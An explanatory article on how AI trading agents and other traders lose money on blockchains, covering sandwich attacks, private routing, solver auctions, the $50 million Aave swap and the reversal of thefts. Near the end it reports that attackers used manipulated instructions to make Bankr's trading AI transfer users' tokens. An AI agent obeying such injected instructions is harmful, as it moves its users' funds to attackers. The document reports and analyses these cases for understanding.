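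An agent that offers to trade with anyone at its own probabilities is much more exposed. An arbitrageur could buy the two narrow ranges from it for 78.33 cents and sell it the wide one for 81.67 cents. The agent would lose $3.34 on 100 shares of each, and a larger inconsistency would increase the loss. Among AI agents, market makers should therefore be the first to lose money from incoherent probabilities. Checking this would require both an agent's forecasts and its trades, but Andrews and Sarkar collected only forecasts, and the Polymarket studies used only market data.

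## Private transaction routing as protection

Ethereum traders can avoid most sandwich attacks just by changing their RPC endpoint, the server that receives their wallet's signed orders. They don't need to change their forecasts, preferences or slippage tolerance. A protected endpoint sends orders directly to block builders instead of passing them to the public mempool, as an ordinary endpoint does.

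### What happens to a protected order

Flashbots Protect and MEV Blocker are two of the main protected endpoints on Ethereum. Both handle a swap in roughly the same way:

1. The wallet signs the swap as usual and sends it to the endpoint.
2. The operator forwards the order to one or more builders and usually shares some details with searchers.
3. Searchers who could profit from trading just after the swap, which is called back-running, bid for the right to do so in an order-flow auction.
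4. A builder puts the swap in a block, followed by the winning searcher's trade, and most of the bid goes to the trader.

The services differ mainly in who sees what. The table follows Flashbots' *Settings Guide* and MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction*:

| Endpoint | Builders that receive the order | What searchers see |
|---|---|---|
| Flashbots, default | Only Flashbots' own | An identifier, the pool, and the fact that it is a swap |
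| Flashbots, fast mode | All registered builders | Everything except the signature, for software running in secure hardware |
| MEV Blocker, default | All connected builders | The order without its signature or slippage tolerance, mixed with fake orders |

MEV Blocker adds fake orders to the ones it shows searchers because anyone can join its auction. A searcher who buys ahead of a fake order ends up holding tokens with no victim to push up the price. If an order is unlikely to attract a back-run, MEV Blocker doesn't show it to searchers at all.

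Builders see the whole order, so the trader has to trust them not to front-run it or disclose it to searchers, as Flashbots' *Quick Start* warns. MEV Blocker requires builders to post a bond, and a builder caught cheating would presumably lose access to later orders. So far, builders seem to have mostly honored that trust. When Heimbach and colleagues looked for attacks on private orders, they found no builder whose blocks contained clearly more than its share of them.

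### What the auction returns

In the pool from the sandwich example, a 20,000 USDC purchase raises the price of ETH from 2,000 to about 2,040 USDC. A searcher can then buy ETH elsewhere for 2,000, sell it to the pool, and make about 142 USDC after the 0.3% pool fee. If the winning bid is 100 USDC, the trader receives 90 USDC, the validator receives 10, and the searcher keeps about 42 before gas. The back-run doesn't worsen the trader's price, because it happens after the purchase. Without the auction, arbitrageurs and validators would have kept all of the roughly 142 USDC.

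Most refunds are much smaller. Flashbots reported in an undated listing on a developer marketplace that it had protected over 27 million transactions and refunded over 400 ETH. That averages about 0.000015 ETH per transaction, or four cents at $3,000 per ETH, though many of the transactions were probably not swaps.

Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, compared four services by sending the same 273 transactions through each in December 2024 and January 2025. The average back-run was worth 0.0035 ETH through MEV Blocker and 0.00088 ETH through Flashbots, although the paper's summary gives 0.0016 ETH for Flashbots. Blink and Merkle, which pay refunds only to customers with an API key, returned nothing to the user. Trades between ETH and USDC produced no back-runs because those pools were deep enough to absorb the trades without a noticeable change in price.

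The authors work for CoW DAO, one of the organisations behind MEV Blocker, which performed best in their comparison. The difference in refunds between MEV Blocker and Flashbots is significant only at the 10% level in a two-sided test. Flashbots' swap prices were also 0.21% worse on average, but this could easily be due to chance.

Traders can give up refunds for more privacy. Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* describes a setting that shows searchers only a transaction's identifier, and MEV Blocker has a "full privacy" endpoint that pays no rebates. A Flashbots user can instead reveal almost everything about an order, including the instructions that contain its minimum amount, in the hope of a larger refund.

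### If no builder includes the order

By default, Flashbots tries to get an order included for 25 blocks, or about five minutes, and then drops it without charging the trader gas. The risk of this depends on how often Flashbots' own builder wins a block. If it had an independent 10% chance of winning each block, about 7% of orders would expire. Fast mode reduces the risk by sending the order to other builders as well, but the trader then has to trust them too.

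Flashbots also doesn't include swaps that would fail, for example because the price has moved beyond the slippage tolerance. A failed attempt therefore no longer costs gas, which makes a tight tolerance cheaper. The delay can still cost money, because at 5% daily volatility the price of ETH typically moves about 0.3% in five minutes. An agent whose order has expired should therefore get a new quote before trying again.

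A trader can instead tell Flashbots to send the order to the public mempool after 25 blocks have passed, or when the next validator doesn't use MEV-Boost and so won't include private orders. Flashbots estimates that such validators propose about 10% of blocks. ethPandaOps' *Proposer Mempool Omissions on Mainnet* (2026) found relay delivery records for 92.9% of blocks between January and July 2026, which suggests the share is now closer to 7%. Relay records can be incomplete, so the true share may be lower still.

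This fallback gives up the protection for a better chance of inclusion. An order can also become public by accident. Flashbots warns that the MetaMask wallet may resend a pending order to the public mempool if the user switches endpoints before the order is confirmed.

### How common private routing has become

Private routing was growing well before most of the studies of it. CoinDesk (2024) reported that private transactions used about 7% of Ethereum's gas in September 2022, 15% at the start of 2024 and about half by August 2024. Mancino and Rezzoli counted transactions instead of gas and found lower shares:

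| Month | Private share of transactions |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 31.8% |
| December 2024 | 35.5% |
| January 2025 | 34.8% |
| February 2025 | 50.1% |

The jump in February may be partly an error. Mancino and Rezzoli labelled a transaction private if it was missing from an archive of the public mempool, so any gap in the archive would raise the measured private share.

Swaps moved to private routing earlier than other transactions. In November 2024, about 70% of ordinary swaps in Mancino and Rezzoli's data were already private, while less than a third of all transactions were. By mid-2026, over 80% of swaps were private or of unknown origin, according to Heimbach and colleagues. There seems to be no equally recent figure for all transactions.

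### Did victims learn to protect themselves?

Mancino and Rezzoli also followed 36,205 users after a bot had sandwiched them in the public mempool for the first time. Within 60 days, 13,473 of them (37.2%) had adopted private routing. The share rose with further attacks, to about 54% after the seventh. About 7.5% of users made no transaction in the 60 days after their first attack, compared with 1–2% after repeated attacks. (The paper's user counts imply 5.8% after the first attack, so the 7.5% may cover only users with exactly one attack.)

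Mancino and Rezzoli interpret the rising adoption as a learning effect. This would fit the claim that exploited traders either correct their behaviour or leave the market. But the study has no control group, so it can't show how many of these users would have made a private transaction anyway.

Adoption of private routing could rise with the number of attacks even if users learned nothing from them, because Mancino and Rezzoli found that users with more attacks also made more transactions overall. If each transaction had a 5% chance of going private for reasons unrelated to attacks, a user who made nine transactions in 60 days would have a 37% chance of making at least one private transaction, and a user who made 15 would have a 54% chance. Mancino and Rezzoli found these same percentages after the first and seventh attacks.

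The 5% is only an assumption, but it could happen in obvious ways. Private routing was spreading throughout the period, and a trading app can switch its users over without asking them. MEV Blocker invites apps to build in its endpoint, "making it a default for all users." A victim who happened to try such an app a month after an attack would appear to have learned to avoid attacks.

Users who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't. Mancino and Rezzoli measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other. Their result of 0.036 means that, ignoring ties, members of one group had lost more in 51.8% of pairs, when 50% would mean no difference. This is some evidence that losses didn't teach users to switch, since larger losses would probably have had more effect if they did. But victims may not know how much they lost,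 because a sandwiched swap completes normally and the wallet shows no error.

There is also some evidence that users learned from attacks. Adoption of private channels was higher among the most frequent victims, although the opposite might be expected, because users who moved all their trades to private channels after an early attack should rarely have suffered seven public ones.

A better test would match each victim with a user of the same app who made a similar swap in the same week but was not attacked. If victims then switched to private routing more often than their matches, the attacks would be the likely reason. Researchers would also need to exclude apps that changed their default endpoint during the study.

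Even without a control group, the study shows that many users were slow to change. About 60% of those who returned after their first attack did not adopt private routing in the following 60 days. Many were active again the same day, and Mancino and Rezzoli suspect that most hadn't noticed the attack. (A later section covers how AI agents and their operators responded to losses.)

### How much protection it gives

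Mancino and Rezzoli's counts for November and December 2024 also allow a comparison of attack rates:

| Route | Swaps | Confirmed victims | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.65 million | 123,030 | 3.4% |
| Private | 8.77 million | 3,126 | 0.04% |

Bots attacked about one public swap in 30 and one private swap in 2,800. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of private routing, because many private swaps probably came from professional traders who are hard to exploit. But even if ordinary users had made only a tenth of the private swaps, including every one that was attacked, their attack rate would have been about one in 280, roughly a tenth of the public rate.

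The 3,126 private victims lost $409,237 in 2,932 attacks, with a median loss of $27. One bot, which the block explorer Etherscan links to the name jaredfromsubway.eth, carried out nearly 65% of the attacks. Mancino and Rezzoli suggest this concentration could be a sign of compromised or colluding private channels.

A more mundane explanation is that some of these orders were never private. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks on private orders, and attribute part of the difference to outages in the archive of the public mempool. Private victims made up only 2.5% of all the victims that Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed, so all of them could be explained if the archive missed one public victim in 40. The bot's share fits this explanation, since a single bot also carried out most sandwich attacks on Ethereum around that time. Mancino and Rezzoli call their estimates lower bounds,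 but if the archive missed public orders, their count of private attacks would be too high.

Some attacks on private orders are clearly real. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 such attacks on Ethereum between July 2023 and June 2026, carried out by seven bots that probably belong to one operator. They counted only bots that specialise in private orders, and checked an archive of public transactions against a second one. The bots made $622,358 before fees.

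### How private orders leak

Order-flow auctions may be the main source of these leaks. About 63% of the victims in Heimbach and colleagues' data appear in the records of at least one of four auction services. The services reject bids that would place a trade ahead of the user's order, but a searcher who has seen the order can still send two ordinary transactions separately and hope the order lands between them. The attacks fit this pattern, with a median gap of 58 transactions between the attacker's purchase and the victim's trade, and 131 between the victim's trade and the attacker's sale.

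Sending an order through two protected endpoints can make it less safe. MEV Blocker shows searchers each order's identifier but hides which orders are real. Flashbots publishes scrambled identifiers for its own orders. A searcher can scramble every identifier in MEV Blocker's feed the same way and look for matches. Any match must be a real order, and the two feeds together may reveal more about it than either does alone. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could trace to an auction, 28% appeared in both feeds.

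Blink gives approved searchers the full order and relies on them not to misuse it. It appears in the records of 62% of the traceable victims, but that doesn't prove the attacker saw their orders through Blink, since the orders may also have leaked elsewhere.

Many of the victims could not have earned a refund. Heimbach and colleagues examined 31,259 cases in which the attacker's purchase and the victim's trade were in the same block. They ruled out a profitable back-run in 62% of them, usually because there was no other active pool to trade against. Showing such an order to searchers creates a risk with no chance of a refund. An agent that trades obscure tokens should therefore probably use a full-privacy setting, but for common pairs the small refunds may be worth having.

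### What agents' wallets do by default

There seem to be no public figures on how many AI agents' wallets use a protected endpoint. Documentation for other wallets suggests that protection often depends on someone turning it on. Privy's *Integrating Flashbots Protect* tells developers who use the company's wallet software to configure the Flashbots endpoint themselves. Family's *Flashbots protection* describes a switch in the wallet's preferences. If agent wallets work similarly, whether an agent is protected depends on a setting its developer may never have considered.

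These endpoints matter less for agents on other networks. Base already keeps pending orders private, although this has failed at least once. In August 2023, a software fault exposed pending transactions there for 16 days, and Heimbach and colleagues found a bot that made 202 attacks during that time, nearly all of them profitable. They also warn that order-flow auctions are spreading to Base and Arbitrum and could show searchers orders there that only the sequencer would otherwise see.

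On Solana, traders can add a flag called "jitodontfront" to an order, which prevents anyone from placing a trade ahead of it within the same bundle sent through Jito. After the flag's launch, bots sandwiched 21.5 million orders from users of the trading application Axiom, which had set the flag on 98.5% of them. Only 16.5% of the attacks on these flagged orders included a tip to Jito, so most attackers probably reached the validators by another route that the flag doesn't cover.

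## Handing execution to competing solvers

An agent that uses a private endpoint still has to choose the exchange, the route and the slippage tolerance. It can leave the first two choices to solvers, who specialise in finding good routes, by signing an intent, which states the result it wants but not how to get it. Solvers then compete to fulfil the intent. The agent mainly has to decide how much to spend and the least it will accept in return.

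### From signature to settlement

CoW Protocol is the largest of these systems on Ethereum. In September 2025 it handled $11.2 billion of trades there, compared with $1.8 billion for 1inch Fusion and $650 million for UniswapX, which use a different kind of auction.

Suppose an agent wants to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH while ETH costs 2,000 USDC on other exchanges. The agent's software asks for a quote and uses it to set the minimum amount of ETH the agent will accept. According to CoW Protocol's *How Intents Are Formed*, the software first deducts network costs, then any fee the app charges, then the slippage tolerance. If the quote after network costs is 9.90 ETH, the app charges no fee and the tolerance is 1%, the minimum is 9.801 ETH.

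The agent then signs a message with the two tokens, the amounts and a deadline. CoW Protocol points out that the message is not a transaction, so it can't execute by itself. In the process described in CoW Protocol's *Flow of an order*, the protocol collects many traders' messages into an auction, and solvers have a set time to propose ways to settle the trades. The winning solver sends a transaction, and a contract on the blockchain checks the agent's signature and the terms before any tokens move. If no solver can deliver 9.801 ETH before the deadline, the order expires and the agent keeps its USDC.

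### One order in two auctions

Suppose Solver 1 can deliver at most 9.93 ETH without losing money, and Solver 2 can deliver 9.95 because it has found a cheaper route.

On CoW Protocol, each solver bids the amount it will deliver. If each keeps 0.01 ETH for itself, Solver 1 bids 9.92 ETH, Solver 2 bids 9.94, and the agent gets 9.94. If Solver 2 could see the other bid, it could win by offering only slightly more than 9.92. CoW DAO (2026), the organisation that governs the protocol, announced in April that solvers can no longer see each other's bids during an auction.

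UniswapX and 1inch Fusion use a Dutch auction, in which the amount a solver must deliver starts high and falls until a solver accepts. Suppose it falls from 10 ETH to the minimum of 9.801 ETH over one minute. Because Ethereum's blocks are 12 seconds apart, the amount effectively falls in steps. The first step is 9.96 ETH, which neither solver can afford. Both can afford the second, 9.92 ETH, so whichever gets its transaction into the block first wins.

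| Competition | Agent receives from sealed bids | Agent receives from a falling price |
|---|---|---|
| Both solvers want the order | 9.94 ETH | 9.92 ETH |
| Solver 2 knows it has no rival | 9.80 ETH | 9.80 ETH |

The small difference in the first row depends on the assumed bids and the length of the steps. A lack of competition matters much more. A direct swap in the pool from the sandwich example would have returned 9.872 ETH if nobody attacked it, so an agent whose order attracts only one solver can receive less than it would have from a direct swap.

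CoW Protocol also lets a solver settle several orders together. All traders who buy ETH with USDC in the same batch pay the same price, apart from adjustments for certain extra gas costs, so none of them gains from trading first. If the agent pays about 2,012 USDC per ETH, another trader who spends 2,000 USDC in that batch receives 0.994 ETH. A solver can also match these buyers directly with someone selling ETH, which saves the pool fee.

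In the original batch auction, one solver won the whole batch. *Switching to the Fair Combinatorial Auction* (Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues, 2025) proposed the current system, which CoW Protocol began to introduce that summer. Solvers now bid on single orders as well as groups, and CoW Protocol rejects a group bid if it gives any order less than a bid on that order alone would. A group bid offering the agent 9.91 ETH would fail because Solver 2 has offered 9.94 ETH for the agent's order alone. From the remaining bids, the protocol picks the combination that gives traders the most in total above their minimums.

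### Where the risk goes

A bot can't sandwich a signed message that has no route and never enters the mempool, but it can still attack the solver's transaction. If the solver has promised 9.94 ETH and a bot worsens the price in one of the solver's pools, the solver has to make up the shortfall. Solvers can avoid this more easily than most traders because they can split an order across pools, send it privately or use tokens they already own. They may also bid a little less to cover the risk, in which case the trader still pays for some of it.

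The trader now depends more on competition among solvers, and some evidence suggests this competition has been weak. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) examined UniswapX's solvers over time and concluded that the market lacked competition. *RediSwap* (2024) found that solvers on both UniswapX and CoW Protocol behaved differently from what the designers intended. It considers the problem worse on UniswapX, where any solver that delivers the required amount can take the order and so has little reason to look for a better price. These findings are two years old and may not describe today's solvers.

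Solvers can also favour one trader over another. In 2025, CoW DAO's *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* described a solver that had settled users' orders together with trades by CoW's own liquidity pools and passed some of the users' gains to the pools. Ranking bids by total gains does not discourage this, because the total stays the same. In one widely shared case, a user sold ether for cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin:

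| Route | cbBTC |
|---|---|
| Simple routes through the main AMMs | 25.97 |
| What the user received | 29.6442 |
| A more complex route on Uniswap | 29.67 |

CoW's rules require solvers to match the simple routes, and this solver beat them by 14%. But the user still received 0.09% less than the more complex route would have paid, and CoW DAO concluded that the solver owed at least the difference, roughly 0.86 ETH. A claim of "price improvement" depends on the route used for comparison, so a solver that looks excellent against a simple route may add nothing for a trader whose own software can find a better one.

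The rule against shifting gains relies on enforcement after the trade. Each solver needs a large bond behind it, which CoW DAO can use to repay users. CoW DAO acknowledged that its monitoring had flagged some of these trades but that nobody had investigated in time. The newer auction's filter should prevent many such trades, as long as another solver has bid on the user's order alone.

### The $50 million swap

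On 12 March 2026, a user of Aave, a lending service on Ethereum, swapped about $50.4 million in deposited USDT for AAVE, the service's token. AAVE was trading at $111.52 that day, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Aave user swaps $50 million in USDT into $36,000*, so the deposit was worth about 452,000 AAVE, but the user received 327.

Aave's interface had sent the order to CoW Protocol. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares the accounts both organisations published two days later. Three solvers had responded to the request for a quote. The best quotes were for AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, but CoW's software rejected them because their routes exceeded an outdated verification limit of 12 million gas. The only quote to pass was for about 329 AAVE.

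The rejected quotes might not have helped. The best route needed around 20 million gas, which exceeded Ethereum's own limit for a single transaction, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*. That trade would have failed even if CoW's outdated limit had not blocked it, although some of the other rejected quotes may have been usable.

An Aave engineer instead put the quote at under 140 AAVE, with a slippage tolerance of 1.21%, in a statement reproduced by Web3 Is Going Just Great (2026). The figure of 329 fits the signed order much better. Subtracting 1.21% gives about 325, and Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* reports a signed minimum of 324.94. The user received 327.24 AAVE, which is 0.7% above this minimum and matches the surplus the engineer reported.

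According to Aave, the interface showed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)" and the user ticked a box accepting a possible loss of 100%. An article listed in Flashbots' newsletter claims instead that the interface showed a good quote and then posted a much worse order. If Aave's record of the warning is accurate, the article's account seems unlikely, because the $5 million quotes implied a loss of about 90% and only the 329 AAVE quote implied 99.9%.

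The order then went to auction. A solver that CoW calls Solver E found a much better route and won two auctions, but never submitted either transaction. It then stopped bidding, and another solver won the third auction with a far worse route. CoW had no way to detect that a winner had repeatedly failed to submit its transactions, and was still investigating the cause when it published the post-mortem.

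### The route and who kept the money

The winning solver withdrew the USDT from Aave and used it to buy 17,957 WETH (ether as a standard token) from a Uniswap pool. The user paid about $2,810 per WETH, but ether was worth only about $2,100, judging by AAVE's market price and the reserves of the next pool on the route. This first step alone therefore lost about a quarter of the money, or $13 million, although Rekt describes it as normally priced.

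The solver then put all the WETH into a SushiSwap pool that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE. Under the constant-product formula, ignoring fees, the first 50 WETH would have bought about 245 AAVE. The other 17,907 WETH bought only 86 more, because a pool cannot pay out more than it holds.

A bot traded immediately afterwards and took out 17,929 WETH. It paid 13,087 of this to Titan Builder, the firm that assembled the block, and kept 4,824. Using Rekt's estimates, the $50.4 million was divided roughly as follows:

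| Recipient | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Titan Builder, including $1.2 million it paid to the block's proposer | $34.3 million |
| The bot, from trades in both pools | $12.5 million |
| Liquidity providers | $3.5 million |
| Aave, as a fee it promised to return | $110,000 |
| The user, in AAVE | $36,000 |

The dollar figures are uncertain, partly because Rekt converts ETH at different prices in different places.

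The Block cites reports that the bot carried out a sandwich attack. Rekt disagrees, because nobody had used the SushiSwap pool in that block before the user's trade. That evidence is convincing for the SushiSwap pool, but it doesn't rule out an earlier trade in the Uniswap pool, where the user's minimum of 324.94 AAVE offered almost no protection. About 860 WETH would have bought that much AAVE from SushiSwap, so someone could have taken about 95% of the WETH before it reached SushiSwap without breaching the order's terms.

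CoW also found signs that the solver's private transaction had leaked. Etherscan showed a label that normally appears only when a transaction has been in the public mempool. A leak would help explain how bots found the trade, but if the bot traded only after the user's trade, the leak probably affected who collected the money more than how much the user lost.

### What solvers don't ask

Better execution could have saved the user a few million dollars, but even at the best quotes the user would have lost about 90% of the money, because the order required trading the full amount at once in a market with too little liquidity for it. A solver looks for the most AAVE it can deliver for the USDT under the terms of the order. It doesn't evaluate whether the trade makes sense or suggest spreading it over several weeks.

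A minimum based on an outside price, such as 98% of the market value (about 443,000 AAVE), would have prevented the loss, because no solver could have filled the order. The actual minimum came from a bad quote, so the contract's check only confirmed that the user would receive about $36,000.

CoW Protocol argued after the trade that blocking such orders "removes choice and can lead to terrible outcomes in some situations," as CryptoPotato's *What Happens When You Ignore Slippage?* reports. Someone holding a token that is about to become worthless, for example, may sensibly accept a tenth of yesterday's price, and neither a solver nor a contract can tell this apart from a mistake. But a default limit that users can switch off preserves the choice. Aave introduced one after the incident, blocking swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user disables it in the settings. A critic of the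 company claimed that its previous interface had a hard limit of about 30%.

These protections are part of the interface, so an AI agent that signs orders through its own software would bypass both Aave's checkbox and its new limit. It would have similar protection only if its developer had built such checks into the harness. Such agents may become more common on CoW Protocol, which restructured its documentation in March 2026 to make it easier for AI tools to use.

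### Weaker pressure on the agent

When solvers compete, an agent can be careless about execution and still get a good price. Suppose two agents each spend 20,000 USDC after a quote of 9.90 ETH. One sets a tolerance of 1% and the other sets 10%, which lowers its minimum to 8.91 ETH. If both solvers bid on each order as they did in the earlier example, both agents receive 9.94 ETH. Their trading records would be equally good, and the careless agent would have no losses to learn from until it placed an order that only one solver bid on.

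Solvers can also make inconsistent preferences cheaper. Suppose an agent with circular preferences swaps $20,000 through three tokens and back to the first, and each swap costs the same share as in the examples:

| How the agent trades | Value received per swap | Loss per circle |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with a sandwich attack each time | 97.73% | $1,331 |
| Directly, without attacks | 98.72% | $758 |
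| Through competing solvers | 99.40% | $358 |

The solvers don't correct the agent's circular preferences, but the agent could complete almost four times as many circles before running out of money as it could if bots attacked every swap. It would still be certain to lose money, but more slowly. A researcher who compared this agent with a consistent one that traded directly might therefore find that the consistent agent lost more on each swap.

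The aftermath of the March swap also complicates the claim that traders correct their behavior after losses. CoW removed its outdated gas limit and Aave added a default block, but the user had not contacted either team by the time of the post-mortems. If the same wallet has no similar loss on Aave later, the new block may be the reason.

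## When losses on a blockchain are reversed or repaid

After the $50.4 million swap in March 2026, Aave promised to return its $110,000 fee, but nobody reversed the trade. The people who run Ethereum could in principle have agreed to reverse it. Blockchain losses are sometimes reversed or repaid, mostly after thefts.

### Changing the ledger

Ethereum's best-known reversal followed a theft in June 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program. An attacker used a flaw in the program to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, into an account where a built-in delay held it for several weeks. Developers used the time to write a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the fund's ether to a refund contract, and most of the network adopted it in July. The new version left the earlier blocks in place and changed only who held the ether from then on. People who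 objected kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

Validators can act much faster by refusing to process a thief's transactions. In May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators blocked the attacker's addresses within hours, which trapped about $162 million, and about a week later they voted to move that money without the attacker's signature. The attacker had already moved the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not block transactions.

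Halting a whole network also stops a thief, but it blocks everyone else's transactions too. BNB Chain's validators did this in October 2022, after an attacker exploited a faulty bridge (a program that moves tokens between networks) to create tokens worth over $500 million. About $100 million had left the network before the halt.

On Arbitrum, an elected Security Council can change the network's software in an emergency without waiting for token holders to vote. In April 2026, three days after a theft from Kelp, it moved about $71 million in ether from an attacker's address to a frozen wallet, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. The council said it had acted with input from law enforcement on the attacker's identity. Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026) reported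 in November that the council had used its upgrade powers again, after a much larger theft from the exchange Binance, and that this had started a debate about how much power the council should have. This power gives traders on Arbitrum some protection against theft, but they have to trust the council not to use it against them.

### Freezing stablecoins

The issuer of a stablecoin, a token designed to track a currency such as the dollar, controls the program that records the balances, so it can block an address within minutes. It can later destroy the blocked tokens and issue new ones to their rightful owner.

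In the Binance theft on 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. Tether, which issues USDT, said it had frozen over $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the attack, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites estimates by TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics firm, that issuers and Arbitrum's council froze about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the loss. The attackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze.

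Returning frozen money takes much longer. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and that about 1.2 billion obtained through fraud and theft has gone back to the owners or to law enforcement. That share, about 17%, is a poor estimate of the recovery rate. The 7 billion includes money frozen under sanctions and the Binance money frozen only days earlier, and it leaves out everything that thieves moved before a freeze.

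Courts may also disagree about who should get the money. On 18 November, a court in Abu Dhabi granted a Binance wallet operator a worldwide order freezing up to $6.5 billion. Five days later, the US Justice Department sued for forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in stolen USDC. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* found that both proceedings covered about $825 million of the same money. The Abu Dhabi order gives way to American orders where they conflict, and the court has not yet decided who owns the money.

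Binance's customers did not have to wait for this. The Block's *Binance* (2026) reports that the exchange replaced the stolen assets with company funds, and that its reserves fully covered customers' bitcoin and USDT two days after the theft. Binance could afford to replace the assets because it had lost only about 4.4% of its holdings. The exchange WazirX was in a much worse position after an earlier theft took close to half of its reserves.

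### What Drift and Kelp users got back

Drift, a derivatives exchange on Solana, lost $295.4 million in an attack on 1 April 2026, slightly more than early reports of $280 million to $285 million. According to its recovery plan (Drift, 2026), it suspended trading and borrowing less than two and a half hours after the attack began. This prevented further losses, but Solana itself kept running, so the attackers could still move what they had already taken.

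The attackers converted most of the stolen funds into ether. In May, four Ethereum wallets held 130,259 ETH, worth about $293 million. The attackers have since sent over a third of this through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins go. They sent about 23,000 ETH in July and another 25,700 on 20 October, according to Stone (2026), in *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million*. Only about $9.2 million, or 3% of the loss, had been frozen by the end of September, and users could not receive that money until law enforcement released it.

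Drift, which now calls itself Velocity, gives each victim one recovery token per dollar lost. The tokens share a pool of money, and The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026) reported that the pool held 3.11 million USDT when claims opened in October. Each token could therefore be exchanged for about one cent. Users who accept this give up their claim to later payments, while those who wait depend on three sources of new money:

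- Tether has committed up to $127.5 million, but Fortune (2026) reported that some of this consists of loans. Some is also meant for relaunching the exchange, and payments depend on the exchange's revenue.
- Other partners have pledged up to $20 million.
- The exchange will contribute 60% to 90% of its net revenue, which came to 31 USDT after the first day.

If users received all the pledged money and frozen funds, that would cover only about 54% of the loss. The rest would have to come from revenue, so full repayment could take many years, if it happens at all.

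Kelp's users did much better. Kelp issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. On 18 April, an attacker sent a forged message to a bridge, which released 116,500 rsETH worth about $292 million even though the matching tokens hadn't been destroyed on the other network. The attacker then borrowed from Aave against rsETH and didn't repay the loans, which left about $190 million in bad debt, according to ForkLog's *Kelp Restores Full Collateral for rsETH Token*. This left most of the stolen tokens stuck in lending services and gave the attacker other assets that were easier to move.

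A group of crypto projects called DeFi United raised more than $320 million for the rescue, and rsETH was fully backed again five weeks after the theft. The group also wanted the attacker's collateral. yyctrader reported in *DeFi United Outlines Technical Path To Make Kelp's rsETH Whole* that the attacker still controlled about 107,000 rsETH. According to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*, Aave's governance voted to temporarily change the price its software used for rsETH. At the new price, the attacker's collateral no longer covered the loans, so Aave could seize it.

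Other projects probably gave Kelp more help than they gave Drift because they had more to lose in Kelp's case. Aave faced large losses if rsETH's backing was not restored, while Drift's losses fell mainly on its own users.

Even the $71 million that Arbitrum's council froze may not fund the rescue. Families with $877 million in unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the money because investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers. Coin-Turk's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH’yi Aave’ye taşıyacak* reported that a federal judge in New York allowed the transfer to Aave but preserved the families' claim, so Aave must hand over the money if they win.

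### Negotiated returns and the Bankr theft

Victims sometimes recover money by letting the attacker keep part of it. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an exchange on Solana, and used his inflated position to withdraw about $110 million. After Mango's token holders voted for a settlement, he returned about $67 million and kept the rest. Drift has offered a 10% bounty on recovered assets, but hackers working for a government that won't prosecute them have little reason to negotiate.

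A smaller sum was recovered after a theft on 4 May 2026 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the attacker used manipulated instructions to make Bankr, a service whose AI trades for its users, transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. According to ThreatCluster (2026), a security news aggregator, 80% of the money was returned after someone identified and contacted the attacker.

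Bankr suffered a second theft about two weeks later. On 19 May, it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets, and it promised to repay all losses. The two thefts happened on different dates and involved different wallets, but some reports confuse them because both apparently involved manipulated instructions passed between Grok and Bankr. The partial return involved only funds from the first theft.

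Reports of the May 19 loss range from $150,000 to $440,000. SlowMist, a security firm, lists the highest figure in its theft database. According to Bitcoinist (2026), SlowMist's founder had found three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, so this figure may include money from elsewhere. MEXC's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* gives a total of $150,000, but Bitcoinist reports that some users said they had lost that much from a single wallet. The Merkle (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more, which seems plausible but is suspiciously close to the value of the earlier theft.

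The Merkle also noted that Bankr had not said when or how it would pay. If Bankr repays everyone, its users will have lost little except time, and Bankr, which built the harness, will bear the cost of the AI's mistake. Bankr would then have a strong reason to fix the weakness, but its users would have less reason to choose a safer agent.

### When exploiting a bot is a crime

Prosecutors charged Eisenberg with fraud despite his settlement with Mango. A jury convicted him, but a judge overturned the conviction in May 2025 (IBTimes UK, *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*).

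A case against two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, ended similarly. In April 2023, they took about $25 million from sandwich bots on Ethereum. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describe how they did it:

1. They sent eight purchases to the mempool as bait when their own validator was due to propose a block. Bots prepared to buy the same tokens first.
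2. A relay offered their validator a block containing the bots' purchases. The brothers signed its header with two important fields set to zero, and the relay revealed the contents without checking those fields.
3. The network rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers free to propose another. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own purchases with sales.

The bots' purchases pushed up the price of the tokens. The brothers then sold their own holdings at the higher price, leaving the bots with tokens worth almost nothing. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about one ETH.

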